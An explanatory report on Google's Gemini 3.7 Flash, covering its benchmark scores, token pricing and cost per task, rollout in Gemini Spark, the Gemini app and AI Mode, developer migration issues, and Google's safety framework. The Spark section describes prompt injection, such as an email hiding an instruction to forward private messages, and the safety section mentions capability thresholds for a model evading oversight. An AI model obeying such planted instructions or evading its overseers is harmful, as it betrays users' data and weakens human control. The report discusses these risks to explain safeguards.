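3.7 Flash does less well on tests where it must produce a finished report, presentation or financial model, which judges then compare with another model's. One such test, GDPval-AA v2, uses tasks from OpenAI's GDPval, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues built from the work of professionals in 44 occupations who had an average of 14 years' experience. The model can run commands and browse the web, and Artificial Analysis computes an Elo score from blind comparisons of the results.

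| Model | GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | Expected win rate of 3.7 Flash against it |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 1628 | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1598 | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1578 | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1525 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1422 | 64% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash scores 103 points higher than 3.6 Flash, a substantial gain, but it still trails all three of the rivals Google chose. Muse Spark 1.2 is another 103 points ahead.

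The judges are AI models. According to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*, the scale sets human performance at 1000, and Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, questioned both the judges and the human baseline. Taken literally, a score of 1525 means that 3.7 Flash would beat the human professional about 95% of the time. That is hard to believe, because the model finishes fewer than one legal task in ten. The ranking of the models is more credible than their scores relative to humans. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 2.1 with a new reference point, so current scores are not comparable with these.

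AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis test, supports the same conclusion. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes 91 tasks from simulated projects lasting several weeks. An agent may have to search hundreds of sometimes contradictory emails, Slack messages and company files, then write a board presentation or build a financial model. The score combines a list of factual checks with side-by-side comparisons of analysis and presentation.

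3.7 Flash scored 1132, a gain of 169 points, which put it just above MiniMax-M3, a Chinese open-weight model. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 was 240 points ahead of MiniMax-M3. Artificial Analysis noted then that Google's models did worse on this test than their general ability would suggest. How often the models check their work may explain part of this. Opus 4.8 viewed its rendered pages about 12 times per task before submitting them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about once in ten tasks. Artificial Analysis did not say whether 3.7 Flash checks its work more often.

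### Computer use and general agent work

The model card has three tests of more open-ended work on a computer, and Terra leads 3.7 Flash on all of them.

| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-2.0 (computer use) | 47.9% | 33.8% | not given | 50.2% |
| Agent's Last Exam (desktop and operating-system tasks) | 26.3% | 24.2% | 33.3% | 28.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 (general agent tasks) | 14.9% | 5.4% | 14.6% | 20.8% |

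The 14-point gain on OSWorld-2.0 is one of the largest on the card. 3.6 Flash's 33.8% on this test is not directly comparable with the 83.0% that Google DeepMind reported for it in July, which came from OSWorld-Verified, a different version of the test. The narrow gap between 3.7 Flash and Terra may not be real. Tabbit's *Google official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* cites a score of 50.6% for 3.7 Flash from Google's September table, which would put it level with Terra. Zeeb notes that the September runs used a "batch tool setting", presumably one in which the model can send several actions at once, which could explain the higher score.

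3.7 Flash made little progress on Agent's Last Exam, where it trails Sonnet 5 by seven points. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0 almost tripled from a very low base, but it still fails about 85% of the tasks and leads Sonnet 5 by only 0.3 points.

Google's September comparison used the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0 and included more expensive models. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 19.1%, Terra 23.6% and Sol 37.3%, while Opus 5 scored 51.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the same month, 3.8 Flash had scored slightly higher than Opus 5. So a Flash model could match a far more expensive one on established command-line tasks but fall far behind it on harder and more varied ones.

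### Science, long context, charts and video

| Test | 3.7 Flash | 3.6 Flash | Sonnet 5 | Terra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Verified (expert questions in many fields) | 53.6% | 51.2% | 31.0% | 51.1% |
| BioMysteryBench, problems humans can solve | 87.1% | 80.6% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| BioMysteryBench, problems hard for humans | 43.5% | 41.2% | 34.1% | 49.4% |
| LABBench2 (biology research tasks) | 82.1% | 76.1% | 80.1% | 81.2% |
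| MRCR v2, up to 128,000 tokens (long context) | 97.0% | 91.8% | 81.5% | 93.5% |
| LVBench (long videos) | 85.4% | 84.2% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| CharXiv, without tools (scientific charts) | 84.5% | 85.2% | 77.0% | 85.9% |
| CharXiv, with tools | 88.7% | 89.4% | 88.3% | not given |

These results moderately support Google's claim about the biosciences. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained about six points on LABBench2 and on the easier part of BioMysteryBench, a test of bioinformatics research. On the harder part, it gained only two points and trails Terra by about six.

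The long-context test hides several similar passages in a long text and asks for a particular one. 3.7 Flash scored 97.0% on texts of 128,000 tokens, about an eighth of what the model accepts, up from 91.8% for 3.6 Flash. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that Google reports a separate score at a million tokens to show how a model performs at full length. 3.6 Flash's score fell to 54.0% at that length. The August card omits the million-token test, so customers who plan to fill the whole context window have no score for 3.7 Flash.

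3.7 Flash improved only slightly on video but leads both rivals by a wide margin. CharXiv is the only test on which it did worse than 3.6 Flash, scoring 0.7 points lower both with and without tools. A drop this small could be chance, but it suggests that the gains on GDP.pdf did not come from better chart reading.

### Where 3.7 Flash is strong and where it is not

The model card has 20 rows of results, including the four coding tests and the Intelligence Index. 3.7 Flash beats 3.6 Flash in every row except the two for CharXiv. It is first in nine: two coding tests, AutomationBench, Harvey LAB-AA, GDP.pdf, LVBench, MRCR, HLE-Verified and LABBench2. Google DeepMind gives scores for Muse Spark 1.2 in only six rows, though, and in only two of the nine that 3.7 Flash leads.

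3.7 Flash is ahead of Sonnet 5 in 16 of the 19 rows that include both, though by less than a point in four of those 16. It is ahead of Terra in ten rows and behind in nine, so the two are about equal overall.

3.7 Flash does best when it has the material it needs and the result is either right or wrong, as with a customer record, a figure from a spreadsheet or a passage in a long file. Independent tests confirm this for business workflows and spreadsheet analysis. For documents, they confirm at least that the model has improved. Terra, and often Sonnet 5, does better when the agent has to navigate a computer on its own or when judges compare the quality of finished work.

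A company could reasonably have chosen 3.7 Flash to update customer records or extract figures from reports, and another model to write a board presentation. The company would still have needed a way to catch mistakes in the records, because 3.7 Flash left many AutomationBench tasks incomplete.

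## The price cut and what a task costs

Through December 31, 2026, Google charges $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On January 1, 2027, the rates double to $1.50 and $7.50. Google advertised the introductory price as "half the original 3.6 Flash cost", but 3.6 Flash has the same discount with the same end date, according to a footnote in Google DeepMind's model card. In mid-August, the two models therefore cost the same per token.

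The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and 3.7 Flash uses more than 3.6 Flash. Measurements by Artificial Analysis suggest that, at equal token prices, a task costs roughly 17% to 40% more on 3.7 Flash.

### What the discount covers

The discount applies to every token charge on Google's August price list for the Gemini API.

| Charge for 3.7 Flash, per million tokens | Through December 31, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
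|---|---|---|
| Input | $0.75 | $1.50 |
| Cached input | $0.075 | $0.15 |
| Output, including thinking | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| Cache storage, per hour | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Batch or Flex (input / output) | $0.375 / $1.875 | $0.75 / $3.75 |
| Priority (input / output) | $1.35 / $6.75 | $2.70 / $13.50 |

Google charges a tenth of the normal rate for cached input, which is text the model has already processed in an earlier request. Batch and Flex are half price for work that can wait, and Priority costs 80% more for urgent requests. A company that processes invoices overnight could therefore pay a quarter of 3.6 Flash's original standard rate until the end of the year.

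The discount doesn't cover web searches. Customers get 5,000 free searches a month, shared across the Gemini 3 models, and then pay $14 per thousand. Twenty searches cost $0.28 at that rate, which can be a large part of the bill for a short job. Google also offers a free tier with limited use, but it may use those customers' content to improve its products.

Google Cloud gives business customers the discount as credits worth 50% of what they spend on the model. It charges 10% more for requests that don't go through its global service, such as when a customer wants the data processed in a particular region.

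### Flash prices since Gemini 3 Flash

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.50 | $3.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 | $9.00 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, at launch | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, introductory | $0.75 | $3.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, from January | $1.50 | $7.50 |

Google tripled the price of Flash with the 3.5 release in May, then cut the output price by a sixth in July. August's introductory price for 3.7 Flash reversed most of the May increase, but it lasts only until the end of the year. Even at that price, 3.7 Flash costs 50% more than Gemini 3 Flash for input and 25% more for output.

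During the discount, 3.7 Flash is cheaper per token than Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Muse Spark 1.2 were in August. If their August rates still applied in January, 3.7 Flash would cost more than Muse Spark for both input and output tokens and only 25% less than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's August price was probably temporary too, since TinyFish's *what gets built at half price* reports that the model's introductory rate expired on August 31.

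Some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are far cheaper. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731, a Chinese model released two weeks before 3.7 Flash, at $0.14 for input and $0.27 for output. Google's discounted output rate is about 14 times as high. The two models are close in general ability when 3.7 Flash runs at low thinking. Artificial Analysis scored the DeepSeek model 52 on its Intelligence Index and 3.7 Flash 51.

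### A worked example

Suppose an agent fixes a bug in 19 steps. Each step adds about 10,500 tokens to the record of the job, which includes the request, the files the agent has opened, its test results and its own messages. The model keeps no memory between steps, so the software resends the whole record each time. By the end, it has sent 200,000 tokens of new material and 1.8 million tokens of repeats. If every repeat comes from the cache and the model writes 40,000 tokens, the bill is as follows.

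| Type of token | Number | Cost in 2026 | Cost from January |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 200,000 | $0.150 | $0.300 |
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.135 | $0.270 |
| Output | 40,000 | $0.150 | $0.300 |
| Total | 2,040,000 | $0.435 | $0.870 |

The job costs about $0.44 now and $0.87 from January. Output makes up 2% of the tokens but more than a third of the bill. Without the discount for cached input, the same job would cost $1.65 in 2026, nearly four times as much. If 80% of the input came from the cache instead of 90%, the cost would rise from $0.44 to $0.57.

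A job's cost rises faster than its number of steps, because each step resends everything before it. An agent that took 38 steps of the same size would send 400,000 new tokens and 7.4 million cached ones, and write 80,000. That job would cost about $1.16, which is 2.7 times as much as the job with half as many steps. The extra planning and tool calls that Google promoted in 3.7 Flash can therefore make a job much more expensive.

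### How Artificial Analysis measures cost and time

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price per token, so Artificial Analysis measures the cost of running its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores. In version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in June, three tests of agent work make up half the score: GDPval-AA v2 (20%), Terminal-Bench 2.1 (16%) and τ³-Banking (14%). The other half covers difficult academic questions, scientific programming, long documents and factual knowledge, including a small part for avoiding invented answers.

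Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 56 at high thinking, four points more than 3.6 Flash. Terminal-Bench has a weight of 0.16 in that score, so the model's eight-point gain there added about 1.3 points. Its three-point gain on τ³-Banking added about 0.4. Artificial Analysis names the higher Elo score on GDPval-AA as another main source of the improvement.

To find the cost per task, Artificial Analysis counts the input, cached and output tokens that a model uses on each benchmark and multiplies them by their prices. It divides each benchmark's total by the number of tasks, then averages the results using the index weights:

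cost per task = sum over benchmarks of (weight × cost of running the benchmark / number of tasks)

The total covers only token charges, for both failed and successful attempts. It excludes, for example, the time a person spends checking the work.

Time per task covers only the time the model spends generating tokens. A real job takes longer if the agent has to wait for tests to run or web pages to load. A model that generates tokens faster can still take longer per task if it generates many more of them.

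### Scores, speed and cost at each thinking level

| Model and thinking level | Intelligence Index | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Flash, low | 51 | $0.16 |
| 3.7 Flash, medium | 53 | $0.26 |
| 3.7 Flash, high | 56 | $0.40 |
| Muse Spark 1.2, extra high | 57 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, maximum | 57 | $0.53 |

The figures for 3.7 Flash use the introductory price. Most come from the launch-day test. The cost at low thinking comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs GPT-5.6 Terra*, a later comparison on the same scale. Terra's cost comes from Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), which still lists $0.40 for 3.7 Flash at high thinking.

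Going from low to high thinking adds five points and makes a task two and a half times as expensive. In August, no model that Artificial Analysis had tested scored higher than Flash on medium thinking for less money. On high thinking, Flash scored one point less than Muse Spark 1.2, which cost the same.

Terra's token prices exaggerate how much more a task costs on it than on 3.7 Flash. Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price, which assumes 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output. For 3.7 Flash, this is about $0.58 per million tokens (0.7 × $0.075 + 0.2 × $0.75 + 0.1 × $3.75). Terra's is $1.70, about three times as much. Yet a task on Terra costs only about a third more, so Terra must use far fewer tokens or reuse more of them from the cache.

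Speed was 3.7 Flash's clearest advantage. It wrote about 340 tokens per second in tests before the release, almost three times as fast as Terra. At high thinking it took 1.7 minutes per task, and no higher-scoring model was as fast. But in July 3.6 Flash had taken only 1.3 minutes, despite writing more slowly at 304 tokens per second, because it wrote fewer tokens per task.

Customers notice the thinking level most in the wait before an answer begins. In a later test, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.7 Flash vs Claude 4.5 Haiku* recorded waits of about 0.8 seconds at low thinking, 4.4 at medium and 10.2 at high. Ten seconds of silence would be awkward for someone talking to a customer-service agent, but it hardly matters when a coding agent works alone for an hour.

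### How much of the saving higher usage absorbed

On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported that 3.7 Flash cost $0.40 per task, 30% less than 3.6 Flash. That puts 3.6 Flash at about $0.57 per task ($0.40 / 0.70). Artificial Analysis did not say whether it had applied the discount to 3.6 Flash, but it almost certainly used the original price. In July, it had measured 3.6 Flash at $0.50 per task at the original price, which would be $0.25 at the discounted price. The $0.57 figure is close to the former and more than double the latter.

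A task costs only 30% less despite the 50% cut in token prices because usage per task has risen by about 40% (0.70 / 0.50 = 1.4). At equal prices, a task would cost about $0.29 with 3.6 Flash and $0.40 with 3.7 Flash.

Speed and writing time also suggest that 3.7 Flash writes more tokens per task than 3.6 Flash. At 304 tokens per second, 3.6 Flash would write about 24,000 tokens in its 1.3 minutes per task. At 340 tokens per second, 3.7 Flash would write about 35,000 in its 1.7 minutes, or 46% more. Artificial Analysis reported in September that 3.8 Flash averaged 48,000 output tokens, 30% more than 3.7 Flash, which implies about 37,000 for 3.7 Flash.

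The size of the cost increase is less certain, because the cost of 3.6 Flash depends on which test is used.

| Basis for the cost of 3.6 Flash | Cost per task at the discounted price | Extra cost of 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| July test, $0.50 at the original price | $0.25 | 60% |
| August comparison, "30% less" | about $0.29 | 40% |
| September comparison with 3.8 Flash | about $0.34 | 17% |

The September estimate comes from a statement that 3.8 Flash at low thinking, which cost $0.24 per task, was 30% cheaper than 3.6 Flash at high thinking. That implies about $0.34 per task for 3.6 Flash. Artificial Analysis was probably using the discounted price for both models by then, since $0.34 is much closer to half the August figure than to the full figure.

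The July estimate is the weakest, because Artificial Analysis changed the index between that test and the later ones. Rounding can't explain the difference between the other two. If "30%" could mean anything from 25% to 35%, the August comparison gives an increase of 30% to 50% and the September one 8% to 25%. Caching is a possible explanation, because Artificial Analysis combines its token counts with live measurements of how often a model's input comes from the cache. A model's cost per task can therefore change even if the model doesn't. In all three estimates, 3.7 Flash costs more than 3.6 Flash when token prices are equal.

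At the same promotional price per token, 3.7 Flash at high thinking still costs more per task in the index than 3.6 Flash. A company that ran 100,000 similar tasks a month would pay about $40,000 with 3.7 Flash, compared with $29,000 to $34,000 with 3.6 Flash. TinyFish's argument that switching between the models was a decision about capability rather than cost is therefore true only of the price per token.

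The company could avoid that increase by choosing medium thinking. At that level, 3.7 Flash scored one point higher than 3.6 Flash at high thinking and cost roughly 10% to 25% less, at $0.26 per task. At high thinking, 3.7 Flash scored four points higher than the older model and cost 6 to 11 cents more per task.

Better results can also offset the cost of the extra tokens. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long coding tasks, 3.7 Flash solves 34% more tasks than 3.6 Flash. If its cost per attempt rose by the same 17% to 40%, its cost per solved task would be between 13% lower and 4% higher. On AutomationBench, where it completes 79% more workflows, the cost per completed workflow would fall by at least a fifth. These are rough estimates, because Artificial Analysis measured the rise in usage on other tests. They suggest that a customer who can't use a failed attempt gets more for the money from the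 new model, even at equal token prices.

### Why later measurements differ

3.6 Flash's Intelligence Index score rose from 50 in July to 52 in August, probably because Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.1.1 of the index in August. The new version uses a new set of tasks and a new grader for τ³-Banking, and new models to grade the academic questions, the long-document test and the test of factual knowledge. Those four tests make up 44% of the index, so an average rise of about 4.5 points on them would raise the total by two. GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis didn't change, can't explain much of the rise, because 3.6 Flash scored 1421 on it in July and 1422 in August.

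Gemini 3.7 Flash's time per task rose from 1.7 minutes on launch day to 2.2 minutes by early September, mostly because the model was generating text more slowly. Artificial Analysis measured 279 tokens per second after the release, down from about 340 before it. At the lower speed, the same output would take about 2.1 minutes. Rounding and the new versions of some tests could account for the rest of the increase. A model may well run faster before its release, when few people are using it, so the September figure is a better guide to what customers got. The model was still 2.7 times as fast as Terra, which generated 104 tokens per second.

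The numbers changed much more when Artificial Analysis made its index harder in September. Version 4.2 added AA-Briefcase and GDP.pdf, and version 4.3 replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA and Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the more difficult Terminal-Bench 4.0. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 39 on version 4.3 at high thinking, 40 at medium and 37 at low. The cost per task at high thinking was $0.93, more than double the August figure, although token prices were the same.

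The new tasks were longer and harder than those behind the earlier $0.40 average. The model itself had not become worse or more expensive per token. The near tie between medium and high thinking is more useful to a customer, because it suggests that the extra reasoning didn't help on these tasks. Artificial Analysis has since moved to version 5.0.1, so current scores can't be compared with the 56 from August.

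### The price from January

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* still lists December 31 as the last day of the discount for both 3.7 and 3.8 Flash. In January, the price is set to rise to $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output. Google could extend the discount, but it recently let a similar one expire. Gemini 4 Carbon had an introductory price of $2 for input and $10 for output through November 30, and Google's *Gemini Developer API pricing* now lists it at the full $4 and $20.

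The increase will weaken the case for 3.7 Flash considerably. Every token charge will double, so the cost per task will too. On the August index, it will rise from $0.16 to $0.32 at low thinking, from $0.26 to $0.52 at medium and from $0.40 to $0.80 at high. If other companies' prices stay the same, 3.7 Flash at high thinking will cost twice as much per task as Muse Spark 1.2 and about 50% more than Terra, and it scored one point lower than both. At medium, it will cost about as much as Terra at maximum, which scored four points higher. At high thinking, it will also cost more per task than Gemini 3.5 Flash, which Artificial Analysis measured at $0.59 in July on an earlier version of the index.

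Few developers will pay the January rate for 3.7 Flash, because Google has been sending Gemini API requests for it to 3.8 Flash since October. 3.8 Flash has the same token prices but costs more per task. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which replaced 3.8 Flash, also costs $1.50 and $7.50, but its cached input costs $0.075, half the January rate for the older Flash models. With the same token use, the job in the worked example would cost about $0.74 on Hydrogen instead of $0.87. Google Cloud plans to charge for writing text to Hydrogen's cache from January 12, which could reduce or cancel that saving.

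## Who could use it in Gemini Spark and Google Search

Google put Gemini 3.7 Flash into three consumer products within two days. Google automatically moved every user of Gemini Spark, a personal agent for paying subscribers, to the new model. In the Gemini app's ordinary chats, 3.7 Flash replaced 3.6 Flash in the model menu. Paying subscribers could also select 3.7 Flash in AI Mode, the conversational part of Google Search, where Gemini 3.5 Flash remained the default. Developers and business customers had access from the first day, but most had to switch to the new model themselves.

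| Product | 3.7 Flash arrived | Who got it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Spark | August 13 | All users, automatically | Date of the move to 3.8 Flash unclear |
| Gemini app chats | Late on August 13 | Anyone using the main Flash model | 3.8 Flash for Pro and Ultra subscribers on September 2 |
| AI Mode | August 14 | Pro and Ultra subscribers who selected it, in English | 3.8 Flash for Pro and Ultra subscribers on September 2 |
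| Gemini API and AI Studio | August 13 | Developers who selected it | 3.8 Flash as an option on September 2 and a forced replacement on October 8 |
| Google Cloud's business platform | August 13 | Customers who selected it | Still listed after the November releases |

### How Spark carries out a task

Google announced Spark on May 19 as an agent that keeps working when the user's phone and laptop are off. Gizmodo described a demonstration in which Google vice president Josh Woodward asked Spark to draft an email using information it had to collect from documents, messages and chats. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Spark combined Gemini 3.5 Flash with the harness from Antigravity, Google's coding tool, so that it could write code during long jobs.

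A user can give Spark a task, such as planning a business trip, and schedule it to start at a set time or after an event, such as a flight delay. The user can also save instructions for recurring work as a "skill". One example in Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* combines a travel-booking skill with an email-writing skill to rebook a room and send a confirmation.

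For a job like that, Spark shows its plan and marks off the steps as it works, and a side panel lists the files it has read or changed. It asks permission before browsing. It can use a remote browser on Google's computers, which keeps running when the user's laptop is closed but stops if a website asks for a sign-in. It can also use the user's own Chrome, which is already signed in to their accounts but works only while the computer is awake.

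Google says Spark should ask for approval before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form. Users must also review its planned edits to shared documents. One exception is Google Tasks, the to-do list app, where Spark can change many private entries at once without asking. When a website needs a password or payment details, Spark may pause so that the user can take over the browser and enter them.

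These approvals limit what Spark can finish alone. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), the July announcement for Malaysia, promised an agent that gets work done "even while you're sleeping". A task scheduled for 3 a.m. can gather information and draft an email, but if Spark asks for approval as intended, the email won't go out until the user wakes up and approves it. If Spark fails to ask, a user who is offline may be unable to stop it, so Google advises against scheduling sensitive tasks.

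Google also warns of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page, email or document. For example, an email might contain a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. Google restricts Spark's browsing to websites and actions relevant to the task. That offers little protection when the instruction is in an email Spark has to read, so the user's approval before sending matters more there. Google calls Spark "an experimental feature in early development" and says its safeguards can't replace the user's supervision.

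Spark can run 15 tasks at a time, and a scheduled task won't start if 15 are already running. Subscribers also have a usage allowance based on computing power, which complex requests use up faster. According to Techlicious, the allowance refreshes every five hours.

### Spark's switch to 3.7 Flash

Spark was first available with Google's Ultra subscriptions, the cheaper of which cost $100 a month. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company began offering it on June 17 in most countries where the Gemini app works, on July 14 in Australia, Canada, Hong Kong, India, Japan and South Korea, and on July 16 to American subscribers to the cheaper Pro plan.

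By August 13, Pro and Ultra subscribers in more than 160 countries could use Spark, according to Google. It was still unavailable in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. That day, Google replaced 3.6 Flash with 3.7 Flash, Spark's third model in less than three months.

Google said the new model made Spark better at using the tools in Workspace, its set of office apps, and more accurate in complex jobs that involve several skills. It gave examples, such as consolidating files, drafting emails and updating status documents, but no figures. The closest evidence is the model's large gain on AutomationBench, which makes an improvement in Spark likely. But agents in that test work without a user approving each step, so the gain doesn't show how much Spark improved.

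Singh (2026), an independent reviewer who used Spark extensively, liked it but found it limited. Singh's Android Authority review, *Gemini Spark is almost a dream AI assistant*, was published 16 days after the switch and described an agent that gathers information from several sources and checks it "as if it were a meticulous researcher". Singh instinctively turned to Spark for jobs within Google's own apps, where Google claimed the gains. But Singh wrote that extensive use of a rival agent, Perplexity Computer, had shown how limited Spark was.

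Singh reviewed the whole product, so the review is weak evidence about the model. Google had made many other changes over the summer, including connecting Spark to Google Keep, Canva, Instacart, Dropbox and any service that supports MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software. In August, it let people assign Spark tasks by voice, as Google's *Turn your voice into action with new productivity features in Gemini Live* describes. A user who found Spark more capable at the end of August could not easily have known which change was responsible.

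In October, Begeek's *Gemini Spark* (2026) still described an assistant that was unavailable in several regions and needed human supervision to avoid mistakes.

### Ordinary chats in the Gemini app

On the morning of the launch, Spark was the only part of the Gemini app with the new model. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini app gets 3.7 Flash & setting to turn off corner media watermarks* that within hours, late on August 13, 3.7 Flash replaced 3.6 Flash in the chat menu on Android, iOS, the web and the Mac. The other choices in the menu were 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Pro. People who had been chatting with 3.6 Flash were moved to the new model automatically.

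Li mentions no subscription requirement for chats. If free users were included, chat users were probably the model's largest audience by far, since Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026) puts the app at more than a billion monthly users. Google did not say how many of them used the Flash model.

On September 2, Google made 3.8 Flash available in the Gemini app to Pro and Ultra subscribers. tbreak's summary of the announcement mentions the app but not Spark. Spark is part of the app and requires the same subscriptions, so it may have switched to 3.8 Flash that day too, but it could also have switched later.

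### AI Mode: an option for subscribers

AI Mode answers searches in a conversation. A user can ask a follow-up question under an AI Overview, the summary at the top of a results page, and continue in AI Mode without repeating the context. According to Newstrends, the links to supporting articles become more relevant as the conversation goes on.

Google added 3.7 Flash to AI Mode on August 14 for Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, in English. Subscribers had to select it from a menu in the search box, where it was listed next to "Auto" and "Pro". Robby Stein, a vice president for Google Search, said the model was better at following instructions and understanding what the user wanted.

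Gemini 3.7 Flash did not become the default model in Search. Search Engine Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 3.7 Flash To AI Mode In Search* reports that Gemini 3 Flash became the default in December 2025 and that Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced it in May 2026. People without a subscription therefore could not select 3.7 Flash in Search, although they could try it through the free tier of the Gemini API.

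The Auto setting makes it harder to tell who received answers from 3.7 Flash, and some people may have used the model without knowing. Google had begun building automatic routing into AI Mode in November 2025, so that software could choose a model for the user, but it did not say whether 3.7 Flash was among the choices. Website owners could use the menu to run the same query on 3.7 Flash, Auto and Pro and see whether the model affected which sites AI Mode cited.

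Gemini 3.7 Flash was the newest model in that menu for 19 days. On September 2, Google added 3.8 Flash, again for Pro and Ultra subscribers (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Using Gemini 3.8 Flash*). Schwartz also wrote in *Gemini 3.8 Flash rolling out in Google Search* that 3.7 Flash had "powered" AI Mode, but this was true only for users who had selected it or whom Auto had sent to it. Schwartz expected Google to extend 3.8 Flash to free users within weeks or months.

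### Developers and businesses

Developers could use 3.7 Flash from August 13 through the Gemini API, AI Studio (Google's website for trying out models), Android Studio and Antigravity. Businesses got it in the Gemini Enterprise app and in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, where they can build their own agents. Google Cloud offered the model from the European Union and the United States as well as through its global service. A company in Paris could therefore build an agent on 3.7 Flash, even though consumers there could not use the model in Spark.

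Developers normally have to name a model in their code, so those using 3.6 Flash stayed on it until they changed the name. However, Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that 3.7 Flash became the default for the API's Antigravity Agent on launch day, so developers who had not chosen a model for that agent got the new one. Two weeks later, 3.7 Flash also became the default in CodeMender, a Google tool for finding and fixing security flaws, according to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026).

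Developers can also request "gemini-flash-latest", a name that Google can point to a newer model at any time. It may never have pointed to 3.7 Flash. Google pointed it to 3.5 Flash in May, and the API changelog recorded no further change through mid-October.

### Changes that could break existing software

The main risk in moving a program from 3.6 Flash was that 3.7 Flash no longer accepted the "minimal" thinking level. A program that used minimal thinking to sort thousands of short messages would have stopped working as soon as its developer changed the model's name. The developer could raise the level to low, which would use more time and tokens, or switch to Flash-Lite.

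Under other rules in Google Cloud's August guide, the model rejects requests that include penalties for repeated words or ask for several alternative answers. It also rejects conversations that end with a partly written answer, which some developers use to force a reply into a certain format.

Gemini 3.7 Flash ignores "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is. A program that sets the temperature to zero for more consistent answers will keep running, but the setting will have no effect, which can be harder to notice than an error. Google Cloud's reference page still gives a default temperature for the model.

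Most of these rules were not new. In July, Google had already told developers to remove the temperature and repetition settings in its *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash*. Developers who had followed that guide therefore had little to change when they moved to 3.7 Flash, while those coming from an older model had more to do.

On September 17, Google released a new version of the Antigravity Agent that renamed its built-in tools and changed how it edits files. Google scheduled the old version to shut down on October 5, so developers who ran those tools on their own computers had 18 days to adapt their code.

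### The forced move to 3.8 Flash

When Google released 3.8 Flash on September 2, it acknowledged that the new model might use more tokens. Developers who wanted to limit their token usage could stay on 3.7 Flash, which Google described as fully supported, according to tbreak. On October 8, after developers had been able to use 3.7 Flash for 56 days, Google removed it from AI Studio and began sending API requests for it to 3.8 Flash.

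Redirecting requests disrupts users less than shutting a model down, because existing programs keep running. But developers had tested those programs on a different model, and 3.8 Flash costs more per task, so a company could have gotten different results and a higher bill without changing its code.

Gemini 3.6 Flash remained available longer than its successor, 3.7 Flash, so developers who had stayed on 3.6 Flash kept the same model, unlike those who had adopted the August release. On the same day, Google began redirecting requests for 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash.

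Business customers seem to have had more time. Google's migration guide for its business platform lists 3.7 Flash alongside 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon, which came out in November.

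## Google's safety assessment

Google found that Gemini 3.7 Flash did not reach any of the capability levels at which Google's rules call for added safeguards against serious harm. The model crossed two early-warning thresholds, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for cyberattacks. Google DeepMind summarized these results in the model card on launch day and published a fuller report later.

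### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the rules for the assessment. Version 3.1, dated April 17, covers misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and large-scale manipulation. It also covers models that might accelerate AI research beyond what society can manage, or undermine human control.

For each danger, Google identifies the main ways a model could contribute to severe harm and sets a critical capability level, the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. The April version added tracked capability levels for harm that is "significant" but not severe. So far there are two, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model's ability to evade oversight.

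| Threshold | What it signals | What Google does when a model reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A critical level may be close | Studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan |
| Tracked capability level | Significant harm is possible without safeguards | Adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and requires internal approval before release |
| Critical capability level | Severe harm is possible without safeguards | Does all of that, writes a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) and applies a recommended level of security against theft of the model |

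Google uses alert thresholds because it runs full assessments only from time to time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the February model card, describes a "safety buffer". Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the critical level, but it can rely on this assumption only if the model it has tested stays below the alert threshold.

Google can release a model that has crossed an alert threshold. The response plan usually consists of safeguards, but Google may also move the threshold if it judges the risk acceptable and the critical level distant. It can release even a model at a critical level if it decides the safeguards are good enough. When deciding, it may consider whether competitors already offer an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

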